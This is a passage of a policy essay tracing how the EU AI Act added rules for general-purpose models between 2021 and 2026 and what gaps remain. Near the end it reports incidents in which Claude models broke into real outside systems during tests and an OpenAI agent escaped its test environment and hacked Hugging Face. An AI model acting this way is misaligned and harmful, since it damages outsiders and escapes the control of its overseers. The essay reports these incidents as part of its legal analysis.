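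These companies had an interest in the omission, because the 2021 proposal already gave them most of what they later lobbied for. But that doesn't prove they influenced it. Before April 2021 there was no draft rule on general-purpose models for anyone to oppose, and the lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory describes began after other institutions had started to write one.

General pressure for a lighter law could have had the same effect without anyone mentioning general-purpose models. Some of that pressure came from inside the Commission. In its first opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market, and in its second it again asked for better cost figures. Still, Commission officials warned in the impact assessment that dominant technology firms might try to shape AI standards to match their own practices, at the expense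 of smaller competitors.

### What other governments wrote

Causes peculiar to the EU were probably not decisive. If they had been, governments elsewhere should have covered general-purpose models and catastrophic risk, but most of the texts the Commission surveyed in its impact assessment were no broader than its own.

The OECD definition refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, which fits a CV screener better than GPT-3. Canada's directive of April 2020 applied to automated decisions in the public sector, such as "whether an application should be approved or denied". An American executive order of December 2020 gave federal agencies nine principles for their own use of AI, including safety, regular monitoring, accountability and that AI should be "purposeful and performance-driven". None of the nine was about loss of control or general-purpose models. The two North American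 texts dealt only with government bodies, so their narrow scope is not surprising. Still, the governments that wrote them also concentrated on particular uses, even though they had no EU product law to imitate.

The UK Government was an important exception. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021), published five months after the Commission's proposal, said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals do not match those of humans. The strategy admitted that artificial general intelligence might seem like science fiction, and that researchers since the 1950s had often promised breakthroughs that stayed about 20 years away. But it added that concern about the technology was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to say less, as the expert group had.

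Under the strategy, the government planned to set up teams within six months to look out for developments relevant to AI safety. Its Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks and check whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. Over a longer period, officials would work with the security services, the military and leading researchers to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

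None of this was binding on companies. The government wrote that its "first focus" was on systems that already existed, and it promised the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world. The passage on long-term risk fills about a page near the end of a document of more than 60 pages, and the promise on catastrophic risks is the last of ten actions in its chapter. The strategy had no rules for developers of general-purpose models either. The government called AI "general purpose" in the economists' sense, comparing it to James Watt's steam engine.

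A bill that addresses a danger must set a duty, specify who has to carry it out and provide a way to check compliance, whereas a strategy can simply mention the danger. It is therefore fairer to compare the British strategy with the Commission's White Paper, which was also a policy document and could have included a similar paragraph without burdening any company. The British example shows that a European government could write such a paragraph in 2021 without embarrassment. Britain had left the EU only the year before, so its officials knew the same product law and had lived through the same scandals. They may have been more receptive because Oxford and Cambridge had well-known research centres on catastrophic risk and London had the AI company DeepMind, but the strategy gives no reason for including the passage.

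### Which explanation fits which omission

Legal habit is the most convincing explanation for why general-purpose models were left out. It explains why EU policy covered a CV screener but not the model inside it. Timing made the habit harder to break, since GPT-3 arrived after the White Paper and only five months before the first draft of the impact assessment. The scandals contributed by supplying examples of programs with only one use. Officials thinking of COMPAS, for instance, would not have noticed that a law on uses could miss anything.

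Loss of control is different because the officials did address it for ordinary products, by requiring human oversight as one would for a machine with an operator. This requirement follows naturally from both product law and the idea that humans are always behind the algorithm. The topic's disrepute best explains why they went no further, and the expert group's dispute shows that this affected a text that fed into the proposal. The UK's strategy suggests that this attitude was common but not universal.

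The omission of catastrophic risk was the least complete. The Commission did cover AI in power grids and water supplies, so officials were willing to legislate for large-scale harm caused by a faulty component in a known kind of system. They left out disasters that would start with a criminal, or with a capable model that had no assigned use. Legal habit explains this pattern better than the disrepute of catastrophic risk as science fiction, since a cyberattack on a power grid is a realistic threat. Under product law, regulators check whether a product works safely in its intended use, and a model can write excellent phishing emails without malfunctioning.

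Industry may have influenced how the Commission handled any of the three subjects, but the evidence of its influence before April 2021 concerns other parts of the Commission's work. Internal drafts and lobbying correspondence from the second half of 2020 could change that assessment, and could also show whether anyone in the Commission had tried GPT-3.

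## How were general-purpose models added to the law between 2021 and 2024?

The Council first added general-purpose systems to the AI Act in November 2021, to exempt them. Within a year it dropped the exemption and gave their providers some of the duties for high-risk systems. In 2023 Parliament wrote separate duties for the models themselves, and the final Act reserves its strictest duties for the most capable ones. Each version had to fit into a law in which nearly every other duty depended on a system's intended purpose.

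### Slovenia's exemption

The presidency of the Council passes to another member state every six months, and the government that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held it in the second half of 2021, collected written comments from 18 governments and presented its draft on 30 November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In this draft, the Council of the EU described general purpose AI systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering and translation. That put GPT-3 in the same category as a dictation program, which does one job but is useful in hundreds of products. The Council also added to the definition of intended purpose that these systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under a new Article 52a, selling or using such a system did not by itself bring it under the law.

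The duties fell on whoever gave the system a purpose that the law covered, or built it into a product with such a purpose. This changed little for the firm in Ghent with its CV screener, which was already the provider. But the draft settled that an employer who pasted CVs straight into the American company's interface would become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The request that the American company "should cooperate, as appropriate" was again only in a recital.

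The American company was better off than under the Commission's proposal, which at least let authorities act against any dangerous AI system, high-risk or not. On a literal reading, Article 52a removed even this power, because no part of the regulation applied to a general purpose system until someone gave it a covered purpose. The Council also excluded research and development that did not lead to a product on the market or in service, so a company could lose control of a model during development without breaking any of these rules.

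The Council justified the exemption by pointing to the complexity of the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to an AI product. That argument is reasonable for the dictation program, because its maker can't know whether a customer will use it in a courtroom or a kitchen. Boine and Rolnick object that the Council was still confusing a system's level of risk with the setting where it is used. If the model itself has a fault, the exemption protects the only company that can fix it.

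The introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the adopted AI Act, links the coverage of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. That explains the rules of 2023 better than it explains this first exemption.

### France's rule on possible uses

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the policy in May. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022) replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. It defined a general purpose system as one that the provider "intended" to perform generally applicable functions, although six months earlier such systems had officially had no intended purpose.

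The new duties applied to any general purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider had to:

- manage risks and control the quality of the training data;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- provide instructions for use;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- check the system's compliance itself, and monitor the system after sale;
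- give downstream developers the information they needed to comply.

The last of these would have helped the firm in Ghent most. The firm could then have demanded information about the model, although the American company could still have withheld trade secrets.

France extended only some of the high-risk duties to general purpose systems, leaving out automatic logs, human oversight, the quality management system and the reporting of serious incidents. Leaving out human oversight is understandable, because a company that sells a text model does not know who will supervise its use. It is harder to see why the company should have to monitor its model after sale but not report a serious incident.

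The high-risk duties referred to intended purpose throughout, so France needed a way to apply them to systems meant for almost anything. Its Article 4b(6) said that, for general purpose systems, any reference to the intended purpose meant their "possible use" as high-risk systems or components. The American company would therefore have had to manage the risks of its model being used to screen CVs, score credit applicants and grade exams, even if it had never advertised any of these uses.

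The company could avoid all this by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the company had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system. If the company learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to take measures against them. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to simply exclude the uses on the high-risk list, which was short and specific enough to copy into a contract.

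France also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which the EU defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover or balance sheet below a set limit. A few dozen good engineers with rented computers can train a powerful model, so a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

These changes would not have stopped the phishing attack on the electricity company, because the new duties concerned possible high-risk uses and writing fraudulent emails was still not on the list of high-risk uses.

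### The objection from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Large AI companies wanted the duties to fall on their customers. According to a TIME article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest requirements should apply to companies that explicitly set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose. In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper containing the sentence "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The TIME article, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), contrasts OpenAI's lobbying with its public calls for stronger guardrails.

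The companies had a reasonable objection to the words "may be used". Almost any model that can answer questions can also rank job applicants, so the French text treated nearly every capable general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider opted out. By comparison, a geotextile manufacturer does not have to meet the standard for dams just because a customer might use the fabric in one.

Boine and Rolnick, who don't share the companies' interests, agree that a provider could not have met some of these duties, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to prepare suitable training data for each.

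But putting the duties only on the customers would also cause problems. Many users of high-risk systems are schools, courts and emergency services with little money or technical staff. A school that wants to grade exams with a text model would need access to the training data and enough information to write the technical documentation, and would probably need to train the model further. Boine and Rolnick think some such users might comply, but that they are more likely to ignore the law or give up on the model.

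So the provider should not have to test every possible use, but it can still tell its customers about its training data and the model's known weaknesses. The French text combined this duty, which providers could meet, with requirements that made sense only when the model's use was known.

### The Czech postponement

The Czech Republic, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU from July 2022, kept the French structure, but the Council's draft of 23 September no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly to general purpose systems. The Commission would first study the requirements' effects and then adopt an implementing act, a set of detailed rules on which a committee of national officials votes and which Parliament cannot veto. The stated reason was to adapt the requirements to the systems' characteristics and to what was technically feasible.

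In the final version, the Council of the EU extended the list to all the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to specify, through implementing acts, how they should apply. A provider could still avoid these requirements by excluding "all" high-risk uses, where the French text had said "any". Until the implementing acts applied, providers had only to cooperate with downstream developers and give them the necessary information, so a missed deadline would have delayed the other duties.

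In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) attributes the postponement to growing disagreement among the member states. The implementing act let them adopt a common position without resolving the dispute, and the Council said in its cover note that member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected that such an important question belonged in the legislative process. Bitkom did not want stricter rules, but it had good reason to complain, since its members could not prepare for requirements that did not exist yet.

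The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December. Kutterer notes that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January. By then the Council had finished its version, so any larger change had to come from Parliament.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a position with a new Article 28b for providers of foundation models. Parliament defined a foundation model as one that is trained "on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

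Parliament avoided the problem of purpose by regulating the model separately from the system. A model is the trained component, and a system is the complete product around it, with an interface and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that ran on a model called GPT-3.5 at its release. In a paper for the final negotiations, the Council of the European Union explained how its approach differed from Parliament's. The Council's article covered general purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, whereas Parliament wanted duties to apply to foundation models before anyone included them in a system on the market.

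Boine and Rolnick list the duties of a foundation model's provider under Parliament's text:

- work with independent experts to find and reduce foreseeable risks, whether to people's health, safety and rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
- examine the sources of the training data and correct possible biases;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
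- reduce the use of energy and other resources;
- write documentation and instructions for downstream developers;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database, with its test results, known risks and the computing power used in training.

Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to tell people that content came from AI, take precautions against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data. All these duties applied whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose. A provider could no longer avoid them by excluding some uses in its terms of service. Parliament also applied the safety requirements to open-source models.

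Parliament's text used the word "corrigibility", which is unusual in a product law. In AI safety research, it means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, so Parliament came close to regulating loss of control at the level of the model. However, the text did not require any particular test, and a provider could have disputed what level of corrigibility was appropriate. The final Act does not mention corrigibility.

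Parliament also required general-purpose models to be predictable. Boine and Rolnick argue that nobody could achieve this in 2023, because a model can produce too many different outputs and researchers could not trace how it arrived at them. They think lawmakers should set the level of safety anyway, and companies should wait to release a model until they can reach it. That position is consistent, but Parliament's vague wording would more likely have led authorities to accept whatever the industry could manage.

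Parliament also did not distinguish between models by size or capability, so a university group with a modest language model had the same basic duties as OpenAI. Kutterer adds that Parliament placed the rules in the part of the law on high-risk uses, where they did not quite fit.

Parliament also continued to regulate uses. It expanded the high-risk list to include systems intended to influence elections, which met part of the Future of Life Institute's 2021 request about marketing that affects how people vote. But this rule, too, depended on the provider's intention.

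### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

Representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text during the second half of 2023. By October they were moving towards a compromise with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected such binding rules and circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

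Under their plan, developers would have had to publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. A public body could have helped write guidelines and check the cards. The code would have carried no penalties at first, but governments could have added some later if companies broke it.

The three governments argued, as the Commission had in 2021, that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology. They also had an economic motive. France had Mistral AI, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies were developing their own models and hoped to compete with much larger American firms such as Google, which could afford compliance more easily than a company with a few dozen employees.

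But codes of conduct without penalties were a weak answer to Parliament's concern. Careless developers would have had little to fear from ignoring them, and responsible developers would probably publish honest model cards without any law. The plan would also have left the firm in Ghent with binding duties for its CV screener, while the model's developer had only a code to follow. Firms like the one in Ghent are European too, and far more firms use general-purpose models than train them.

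The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after about three days of talks. Kutterer analysed a draft that leaked the day before. Parliament got binding duties for every general-purpose model, and the governments that wanted self-regulation got a substantial role for codes, which providers could use to show that they complied. The strictest duties applied only to a small group of models.

The size of this group depended largely on a threshold for training computation. According to Kutterer, the negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a 100,000-fold range, and settled on 10^25.

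The negotiators were also still rewriting the exemption for open-source models in the last days of the talks. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) exempted models whose developers published the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use them. It kept some obligations for these models but put several in square brackets, apparently because the negotiators had not yet agreed on them.

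The governments, including the three that had objected, endorsed the deal in February 2024. Parliament approved the final text in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### What the final Act requires

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. According to recital 98, a model has enough generality if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of unlabelled data. GPT-3 easily meets this test, but BERT does not. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would also pass, although it did most tasks badly.

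Under Article 53, the provider of any such model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give downstream developers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with their own duties;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

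Providers of open-source models need only follow the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless their model has systemic risk. This list of duties is shorter than the one in Parliament's position. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to describe the model, not reduce any risks. But the firm in Ghent now has a legal right to information that in 2021 it could only have asked for.

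The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain.

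Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

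These duties apply to the company that makes the model, whatever its customers do with it. The Commission's new AI Office supervises compliance with them, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The company can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a European standard.

The definitions are rather circular. Kutterer points out that lawmakers define systemic risk by high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without stating which capabilities create which risks. She also asks what happens to a danger that already exists in smaller models. In 2023, OpenAI published a list of risks for GPT-4 that included disinformation, help with weapons and cyberattacks. Most of these risks had already appeared in smaller predecessors. If "specific to" the most capable models means that a risk must be new, many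 of them would not count. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, but a company could use the wording to dispute its duties.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole training process, not the speed of the computers.

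One can estimate the total for a language model from its size and the amount of text. For each token of training text, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the result is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. It would have needed roughly 32 times as much computation to exceed the threshold. GPT-3 first exposed the gap in the 2021 proposal, but it would not have had to meet the strictest of the rules that filled that gap unless the Commission had designated it separately. The lowest threshold the negotiators discussed was 10^21 operations, and GPT-3 used more than 300 times that amount.

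Computation is a practical criterion because companies plan and pay for their computers before training, so they usually know early whether a model will reach the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. A test for dangerous abilities would more directly address lawmakers' concerns, but nobody can run one before the model exists, and Kutterer notes that the available benchmarks were expensive and disputed.

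The disadvantage is that computation measures what a developer put into a model, not what the model can do. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful over time, since smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones in 2023. Lawmakers partly anticipated this. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and can designate a model below it based on other criteria, such as its size, the quality of its data, its test results or its number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks.

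This is much more flexible than the power to extend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can act without first finding an intended purpose in one of eight areas or waiting for documented complaints.

### Loss of control and weapons in recital 110

Recital 110 contains the passage missing from the 2021 proposal. It lists risks that call for attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", and says that models may make it easier to develop or use weapons. It also names cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

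Only two passages in the 2021 proposal came close to addressing catastrophic risk. Recital 48 called for built-in constraints in high-risk systems, and recital 34 mentioned danger to life on a large scale if AI failed in a power or water supply. Neither dealt with a model that someone might use to make a weapon or that might pursue goals its developers had not intended. The closest precedent is the expert group's December 2018 footnote about an AI that builds its own successors and loses its alignment with human values. The group dropped most of that warning, but five years later lawmakers put the same two ideas into a recital.

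They took much of the wording from other governments' texts. The phrase about control comes almost unchanged from the declaration that the EU and 28 countries signed at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023. The passages on weapons and self-copying models closely follow a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 had published two days before the summit. France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both documents. Because the governments had just acknowledged these risks, an official who wanted them in the AI Act no longer had to defend them as a personal prediction.

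The same recital also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Kutterer describes a fierce debate in 2023 between researchers who worried about extreme future risks and others who wanted attention for existing harms. She thinks this debate, time pressure and the example of other EU laws all contributed to the vague concept of systemic risk. The recital's breadth made agreement easier, but it also means a provider has to consider discrimination and the loss of human control under a single heading.

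The recital matters because Article 55 requires some providers to assess systemic risks, and the Commission can use the recital as a strong argument that these include loss of control and weapons. In the phishing example, the American company would now have to consider how its model might help attackers, if the model is capable enough to fall under Article 55. A company with a less capable model has no such duty, even if that model's emails fool just as many employees.

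### A wider risk-based law or a second law?

Kutterer denies that the new rules abandoned the risk-based approach. She writes that systemic risks are not limited to a particular use, so the negotiators had to widen the law's categories. They still matched the duties to the risk, with light duties for most models and heavy ones for a few. She also sees the information duties as continuing the cooperation that the Commission requested from suppliers in 2021. The new rules would burden a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models.

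She compares the structure to the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that sets basic duties for all online platforms and requires the very large ones to assess the risks they pose to society. The AI Act now similarly sets basic duties for models and additional ones for the most capable.

This is convincing about risk, but a law can be based on risk without being based on use. In 2021 the Commission judged risk mainly by a system's purpose. Under the new rules, the AI Office judges it by the model's capabilities, and can do so before anyone has chosen a use. France, Germany and Italy had objected to this change.

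The rules on general-purpose models work almost as a separate law within the AI Act. The negotiators put them in their own chapter, with a different test, different duties and a different supervisor from those for high-risk systems. The final Act still defines intended purpose almost exactly as the Commission did in 2021, and a CV screener is high-risk for the same reason as before. If Parliament and the Council repealed the chapter on general-purpose models, most of the rules on high-risk systems would work as they did in the original proposal. They could also have passed the chapter as a separate regulation without rewriting much of it.

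The two parts are connected mainly by the information that a model's provider must give to downstream developers. A product can be covered by neither part. Kutterer asks why lawmakers did not extend the new duties to highly capable models with a narrow function. One example is the drug-discovery model that found 40,000 potential chemical weapons. It performs a single kind of task, so it is not a general-purpose model, and searching for new molecules is not on the list of high-risk uses.

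## What limits of the 2021 design remain in the law?

As of December 2026, companies must follow the rules on general-purpose models that Parliament and the Council added to the AI Act, but most of the rules the Commission designed in 2021 do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its web page about the law, still describes rules for "specific uses of AI" in four levels of risk. Four features of the law could be remnants of that older approach: separate rules for models and systems, duties that begin when a company puts a product on the market, a fixed amount of computation as the test for dangerous models, and supervisors set up for product safety. Some of these come from the 2021 design, while others would cause problems in any law on AI.

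### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act, such as the one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The AI Office's power to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
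| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last three dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The duties for Annex III would otherwise have started in August 2026.

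The five-person firm in Ghent with its CV screener therefore has no high-risk duties until December 2027, and may have none after that. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If the American company replaces the text model underneath the screener, that may count as such a change. The American company has had duties since August 2025. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm would have had many duties and the American company hardly any.

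For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties on models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the Office can order a model off the market.

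The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

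Most of the detail on systemic risk is in a Code of Practice from July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code voluntary, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and explain that the chapter concerns only the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a provider must always assess under the chapter:

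- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. It then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds safeguards if it is not, and repeats the process. In the example of the phishing attack on the electricity company, the American company would have to test how much its model helps such an attacker before deciding whether to sell the model.

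Loss of control appeared in a disputed footnote in 2019 and is now on a short list of subjects that are compulsory, but only for companies that sign the Code. Other companies can show in another way that they comply with the Act. Parliament and the Council also noted in the omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office does not have to assume that a company that follows the Code also follows the law.

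### Separate rules for models and systems

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, examine how well the law fits the way companies now build AI. They wrote the paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, with support or input from its members, including Amazon and Microsoft. They argue that ChatGPT cast doubt on two assumptions in the 2021 proposal: that an AI system has a particular purpose, and that the company selling the system also controls the model inside it.

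Lawmakers wrote separate duties for models, rather than leaving all responsibility with the makers of systems, partly to stop system makers and model makers from blaming each other. System makers were already arguing that they could not take responsibility for faults in somebody else's model, and model makers replied that risks arise only when someone builds a product.

This is a clear improvement for the firm in Ghent. The American company has to document what its model can and cannot do. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25(4) will also require the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

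The law requires much less cooperation after something has gone wrong. Suppose a small company builds a chatbot for hikers on a modest general-purpose model, and a user dies after the chatbot says a deadly mushroom is edible. Advising hikers is not a high-risk use, and the model is not capable enough to count as a systemic risk. Meyers and colleagues point out that only the chatbot's maker would then have a duty to report, under general product-surveillance law, and only if it has reason to believe the product is dangerous. The model's provider does not have to report the death or warn anyone else, such as a second company whose cookery app may have the same fault.

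AI agents fit the division worst. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Suppose a firm sells an office agent that uses one company's model to plan its work, another's to write code and a third's to read documents. The agent books flights one day and ranks job applicants the next at a manager's request.

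This agent is a complete system, so the duties on models do not apply to it directly. Meyers and colleagues argue that the high-risk rules do not suit it either, because an agent can move in and out of the high-risk categories from one task to the next. They add that the law places most duties on the provider, although the customer controls much of the danger by choosing the agent's goals and permissions. The Act has a category of "general-purpose AI systems" but very few rules for it.

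The AI Office supervises the three models in this example, and a national authority supervises the agent. Each model's provider can assess its own product carefully and still miss what happens when the planning model passes a bad instruction to the coding model. The Code helps a little, because companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to take account of the software around a model as far as they can foresee it. But they also acknowledge that the chapter is for models and not systems, and they can hardly foresee every combination.

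The omnibus brings the two sets of rules closer together by having the AI Office supervise both an agent and its model when they come from the same company or corporate group. The office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order access to the agent, and impose penalties for each day the company fails to obey. This should cover many of the most capable agents, since the large AI companies sell agents that run on their own models.

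But Parliament and the Council made exceptions for regulated products, law enforcement, the courts and critical infrastructure. If an AI company sells its own agent as a safety component for an electricity grid, a national authority remains responsible for the agent. In 2021, critical infrastructure was the only entry in Annex III that the Commission justified by the danger to life on a large scale. National officials may well know their grid better than the AI Office does, but they are less likely to understand the model.

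Lawmakers also included "Agentic AI" in the omnibus's list of technologies that outside testing bodies can apply to assess, under "other emerging AI technologies". The entry helps authorities check whether a testing body has the right expertise, but it creates no duties for the makers of agents.

Any law would have to divide responsibility between a company that trains a model and the hundreds of others that build on it, and would struggle with a product whose tasks change every day. The gap between the rules for systems and the rules for models is more specific to this law. Lawmakers inherited a structure in which a system's duties depend on its purpose, and they added duties for models but wrote little for systems that have no specific purpose.

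Lawmakers have since shown that they can write a rule for general-purpose systems. The new ban on AI-made sexual images covers systems that providers intend for this purpose, and also any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The provider of a general image generator can't escape the ban by not advertising that use. It has to train the system to refuse, filter the results or find another measure that works. Lawmakers could have used the same approach for systems that help users write phishing emails.

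The same law, though, ties another definition more closely to purpose. An AI component now has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component. The Commission's 2021 focus on purpose therefore still shapes new provisions as well as old ones.

### Models that a company has not released

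In the text of the AI Act with the omnibus changes marked (Osborne Clarke, 2026), Article 2(1)(a) still applies the duties on general-purpose models to providers who place them "on the market" in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to recital 97, the duties also should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

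It is unclear how much this last exception covers. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next model could call this an internal process, but the AI Office could reply that the company's next product depends on it.

Events in 2026 made these exclusions important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had given the models internet access. In a similar incident, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In both cases, a test harmed outsiders without any customer having used the model.

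By October the Commission had asked both companies about these incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) described them as attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the matter as the first test of the Act's limits. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

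*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale and use. If the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU, the company had these duties, and it would be odd if they lapsed during a test. If it was a new model that nobody outside the company could use, Article 2(8) appears to exclude the test, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

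Companies that sign the Code promise more. The law firm Kennedys explains that signatories' safety frameworks, which set out how they manage systemic risks, should cover models still in development. Signatories should also complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. A company could therefore keep a model in the laboratory for a year without completing the full assessment, although it should already have some safeguards in place.

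The law still defines a "serious incident" as the 2021 proposal did, by harm that an AI system leads to, such as death, serious damage to health or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Meyers and colleagues mention criticism that this wording is ambiguous for models with systemic risk. A break-in at a software platform that caused no injuries or power cuts might not qualify, even though it is the clearest warning of loss of control that officials are likely to get. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, so the company apparently did not use the ambiguity to avoid reporting. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post".

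OpenAI has since introduced internal rules that treat the use of a model by company staff as a stage with its own dangers, which the Act does not do. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

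There are good reasons to give laboratories some freedom before release. A company has to let its model try to break into computers to find out whether it can, and companies might run fewer experiments if each one brought the full set of legal duties. Officials would also struggle to supervise thousands of training runs, most of which never lead to a product.

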